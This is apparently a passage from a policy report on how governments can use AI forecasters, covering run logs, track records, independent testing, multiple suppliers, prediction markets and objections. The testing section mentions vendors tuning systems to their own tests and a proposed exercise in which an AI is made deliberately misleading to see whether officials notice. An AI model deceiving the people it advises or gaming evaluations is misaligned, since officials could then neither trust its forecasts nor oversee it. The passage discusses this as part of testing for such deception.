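An official can skew an AI forecast without tampering with the system, by asking the same question repeatedly and quoting the highest answer. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of five percentage points, picking the highest of ten adds nearly eight points on average, which turns 30% into about 38%. A log prevents this if it records every run before the outcome is known, with the exact wording, the time and the model version. It also prevents vendors from showing only their successes. Storing the log costs almost nothing, but somebody has to write resolution criteria and settle the questions. The log can also be sensitive, since a foreign ministry's questions would reveal much of what it is planning. Such a ministry could keep its log secret and let auditors inspect it.

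Reporting the track record separately by subject and time horizon helps keep officials from assuming that a system that forecasts elections well is as good on other subjects. Forethought wants developers to publish where their systems do badly as well as where they do well. But dividing the record this way leaves small samples. If a ministry divides 1,000 resolved forecasts evenly among ten subjects and four horizons, each group has 25. Squared errors typically have a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, so each group's Brier score has a standard error of 0.03, which is close to the gap of about 0.04 between superforecasters and ordinary people. Many entries should therefore read "not known", which is still useful to an official who would otherwise have assumed that the system did well.

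There are hardly any outcomes to learn from for forecasts more than a year ahead, so Forethought suggests using forecasts of one to twelve months to find out which kinds of reasoning work. People have to be able to understand the lessons, such as that arguments from analogy tend to mislead. If the lesson is only that some very long prompt gets good scores, nobody can judge whether it will hold for a question about 2050.

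Independent testing guards against vendors tuning their systems to their own tests. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, which would be a problem for a ministry using an AI company's model to forecast the effects of AI regulation. Testers can also examine whether a system could mislead its users. In one test Finnveden proposes, a team makes an AI as subtly misleading as it can and checks whether the people the AI advises notice. If they don't, officials should assume that a disloyal system could fool them too. The main drawback of testing is delay. Bots have been improving by about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale, so a ministry that takes six months to test each system misses about five points of improvement.

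Using several suppliers protects a government from one company's slant, technical failures or price rises. Finnveden would also have rival political camps train their own truth-seeking AIs. If both camps' systems predicted that a tax cut would widen the deficit, neither side could easily dismiss the prediction as propaganda. The prediction could still be wrong, since models share many mistakes. A few extra forecasts cost little, but each supplier needs a contract and a security check. Officials with several forecasts can also pick the most convenient one, so the ministry should decide in advance how to combine them.

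Publishing the reasoning behind a forecast lets outsiders catch a misread date or an unreliable source. It also shows manipulators which sources to target, and if the forecast is of something like a bank run, publication could help cause it. British guidance already lets departments leave a model off the public list for national security reasons or because people might change their behaviour if they knew about it. Publishing after the question resolves avoids most of the danger, but by then it is too late for critics to improve the decision.

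Finally, a named official should make the decision, so that nobody can blame a bad policy on the computer. Sarma and colleagues point out that two people can accept the same forecast and reasonably choose differently because of different aims, constraints and tolerance for risk. The official might still follow the AI without question, since someone who overrules it and is wrong looks foolish, while someone who follows it has an excuse. Requiring a written reason in both cases would reduce this imbalance but add paperwork.

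### Prediction markets as referees

When AI forecasters disagree about how well a president will do, Alexander proposes having them bet against each other in a prediction market. People could then follow whichever AI wins the most money, or ignore the individual systems and use the market price.

A simple model shows how this would work. Suppose each AI stakes its money so as to maximise long-run growth, a strategy called Kelly betting. If AI number *i* holds a share *wᵢ* of the money and believes the probability is *pᵢ*, then

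Price = Σ wᵢpᵢ

New share if the event happens = wᵢpᵢ / price

If two AIs with equal funds assign an event probabilities of 20% and 60%, the market price is 40%. If the event happens, the first AI's share of the total funds falls from 50% to 25% and the second's rises to 75%, which gives the second three times the first's influence on the next price. These new shares match what Bayes' rule would give for updating one's belief about which AI is right, and the market produces them without a committee having to do the calculation.

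But the market's early prices depend on who starts with the most money. If the first AI had 90% of the funds, the price would be 24%. A government could subsidise its preferred system this way, though it would lose money if the system was wrong. Each AI's share of the money also changes only when questions resolve, so the market can't quickly settle a dispute about 2050. Bets on policies that nobody adopts get refunded, and the prices of bets on adopted policies have the confounding problem described earlier.

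Alexander expects cheap AI labour to solve the shortage of traders in prediction markets, with hundreds of agents betting on every question and members of the public proposing questions of their own. More agents won't help much if they run on the same few models. For short-range questions, a ministry could get most of the benefit of a market by logging and scoring rival systems' forecasts itself. A market is more attractive when people don't trust the ministry to do the scoring.

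### Objections to consulting AI forecasters at all

Some policy experts doubt the forecasts themselves. In the Atlantic Council's *AI and the future*, Tess deBlanc-Knowles would not trust current systems to forecast global affairs, because these depend heavily on human decisions that follow no predictable pattern. That interview came before the live tests in which AI matched experts, and unpredictable leaders are a problem for human forecasters too. A narrower point from a colleague, Emerson Brooking, still holds. A policymaker who asks a chatbot what will happen next will be poorly served, because the question has no resolution criteria and the answer has no track record.

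Harford accepts that the forecasts may be accurate but worries about what officials lose by not making them. Officials who leave forecasting to an AI miss the thinking involved, just as someone who has an AI write an essay misses the thinking that goes into drafting it. Harford also cites research by Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes, which found that people usually become less politically polarised when they compete in forecasting tournaments. Harford suggests this is probably because nobody forecasts well with a closed mind. Reading an AI's answer is unlikely to have that effect. Officials can avoid the loss by recording their own probability before they see the AI's, and most never enter a tournament, so they have little to lose. The greater risk is that a finance ministry looking for savings may see an $8 forecast as a replacement for the few human forecasting programmes that survive.

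Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, argues that AI should support policymakers' judgment rather than replace it. On this view, predictions present the future as fixed, whereas foresight explores several futures, including unlikely and desirable ones, and involves the public in choosing among them. But a forecast of 30% hardly presents the future as fixed, and causal forecasts for different policies show how much the choice of policy matters. Alexander and Sarma and colleagues also leave value judgments to people. People make some of those judgments before the final decision, however, because whoever writes the questions decides which outcomes count. A justice ministry that asks only about reoffending, for example, will get no forecasts of how fairly prisons treat people.

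Carissa Véliz points out that the surest predictions are those someone enforces, which raises the question of whom prediction serves. A government that expects a protest to grow can ban it, but protesters who expect the ban can do little about it. Forethought replies that forecasting tools do the most good when many people have them, and Finnveden wants opposition parties to get them at about the same time as governments, which is possible at current prices. However, Forethought also warns that if more computing power keeps improving forecasts, the richest users could outmanoeuvre everyone else. Even with equal access, people wouldn't have equal power to act on forecasts. A government could partly answer the objection by using AI to forecast events and the effects of policies, but never what named individuals will do.

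Alexander himself raises the hardest objection, which is that governments already adopt policies no honest expert supports, so it is unclear why one more expert would change anything. People with excellent chatbots on their phones still repeat false claims they could quickly check. Alexander hopes that several years of strikingly good forecasts would gradually build trust, much as some bad calls by experts in the late 2010s and early 2020s reduced it. This is possible but speculative, and the intelligence community's prediction market had a good record for years without gaining much trust.

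Speed is a better reason to expect AI forecasters to make some difference. Gilbert describes watching four men in Downing Street write a policy overnight to be announced in the morning. An AI forecaster could have answered their questions in time, which no panel of superforecasters could have done. But the men might not have consulted one, since Gilbert also describes policymakers who avoid measurable outcomes so that nobody can hold a failure against them. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* expects that building good forecasting tools will eventually stop being the hard part. Getting them used depends on someone inside the organisation who is willing to risk their reputation for it.

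A government could rely less on such volunteers by requiring every large reform to come with a recorded forecast of its main promised benefit. For the probation reform, the forecast might have given the chance that new offences per reoffender would fall within three years. A minister could still have gone ahead after a forecast of 15%, but would have had to sign a statement explaining why.
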